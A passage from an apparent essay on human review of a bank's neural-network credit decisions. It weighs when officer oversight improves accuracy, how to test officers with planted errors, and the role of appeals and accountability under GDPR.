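Suppose she catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct recommendations. If the network is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 files contain 50 errors. She corrects 30 of them and spoils 19 correct recommendations, which leaves 11 more correct decisions than the network would have made alone. If the next version is wrong only 2% of the time and she reviews as accurately as before, she corrects 12 errors and spoils about 20 correct recommendations, which leaves about 8 fewer correct decisions than the network would have made alone. The bank therefore has to repeat the calculation whenever it updates the network, because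 human correction may no longer improve the decisions.

The test needs a fair number of cases. If an officer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. A bank could pool all its officers' results to judge the arrangement as a whole. This takes fewer cases per officer, but the pooled result would not show which officers catch almost nothing.

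Planted errors can also overstate how well officers catch mistakes. If one test file in five is wrong but only one real file in fifty, officers may expect errors during the test and look harder than usual. The bank should keep planted errors rare and mix them into ordinary work. Between tests, it can check, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, and whether overseers still ask for more information when the stakes rise.

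They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people change their behaviour to suit whatever their employer measures. An officer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a file open without reading it. A bank will probably get more accurate figures if it uses them to fix schedules and interfaces than if it uses them to punish people.

Some errors can't be planted in a test because nobody knows the right answer. A misread payslip is clearly wrong, but a network's estimate that a sound applicant has a 40% chance of default may not be. Tests with known answers therefore measure how well officers catch checkable mistakes, but not how well they judge uncertain cases.

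### Contesting a decision and answering for it

Someone who accepts all of this could still defend human oversight, because it has purposes besides catching errors. An applicant may need a person to hear her objection, and someone has to be accountable for the bank's decisions.

These purposes don't require an officer to review every file. Under the GDPR and the British rules, people can obtain human intervention after an automated decision. Such a review meets some of the five conditions more easily than routine oversight does. The applicant brings information that the network didn't have, such as proof that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. The reviewer knows which point is in dispute and has a reason to look closely. If 1,000 people are refused and 50 object, spending an hour on each objection takes 50 hours, the same as spending three minutes on each of the 1,000 files.

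A serious weakness of appeals is that many people with good grounds won't make one. They may not know they can, or may assume the computer is right. They also can't object to a reason they never received, so the right to contest depends on the explanation that the Court of Justice requires. A bank can partly compensate by having officers review a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. If mistakes are as common there as among the appeals, the appeals process is missing most of the people it is meant to protect.

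Responsibility is a weaker argument for having an officer review the network's decisions, since the executives who control the system can answer for its refusals. If the five conditions for oversight aren't met, the officer's signature mainly protects those executives from blame. Green's proposal would require them to justify their choices before the bank starts using the system.

A bank should test its appeals process, even though the value of the process doesn't depend on whether it improves average accuracy. The bank can record how many refused applicants appeal, how long they wait and how many succeed. A success rate close to zero might mean that the network's refusals are sound or that reviewers merely confirm them. To find out which, the bank could give reviewers some old appeals known to be justified.
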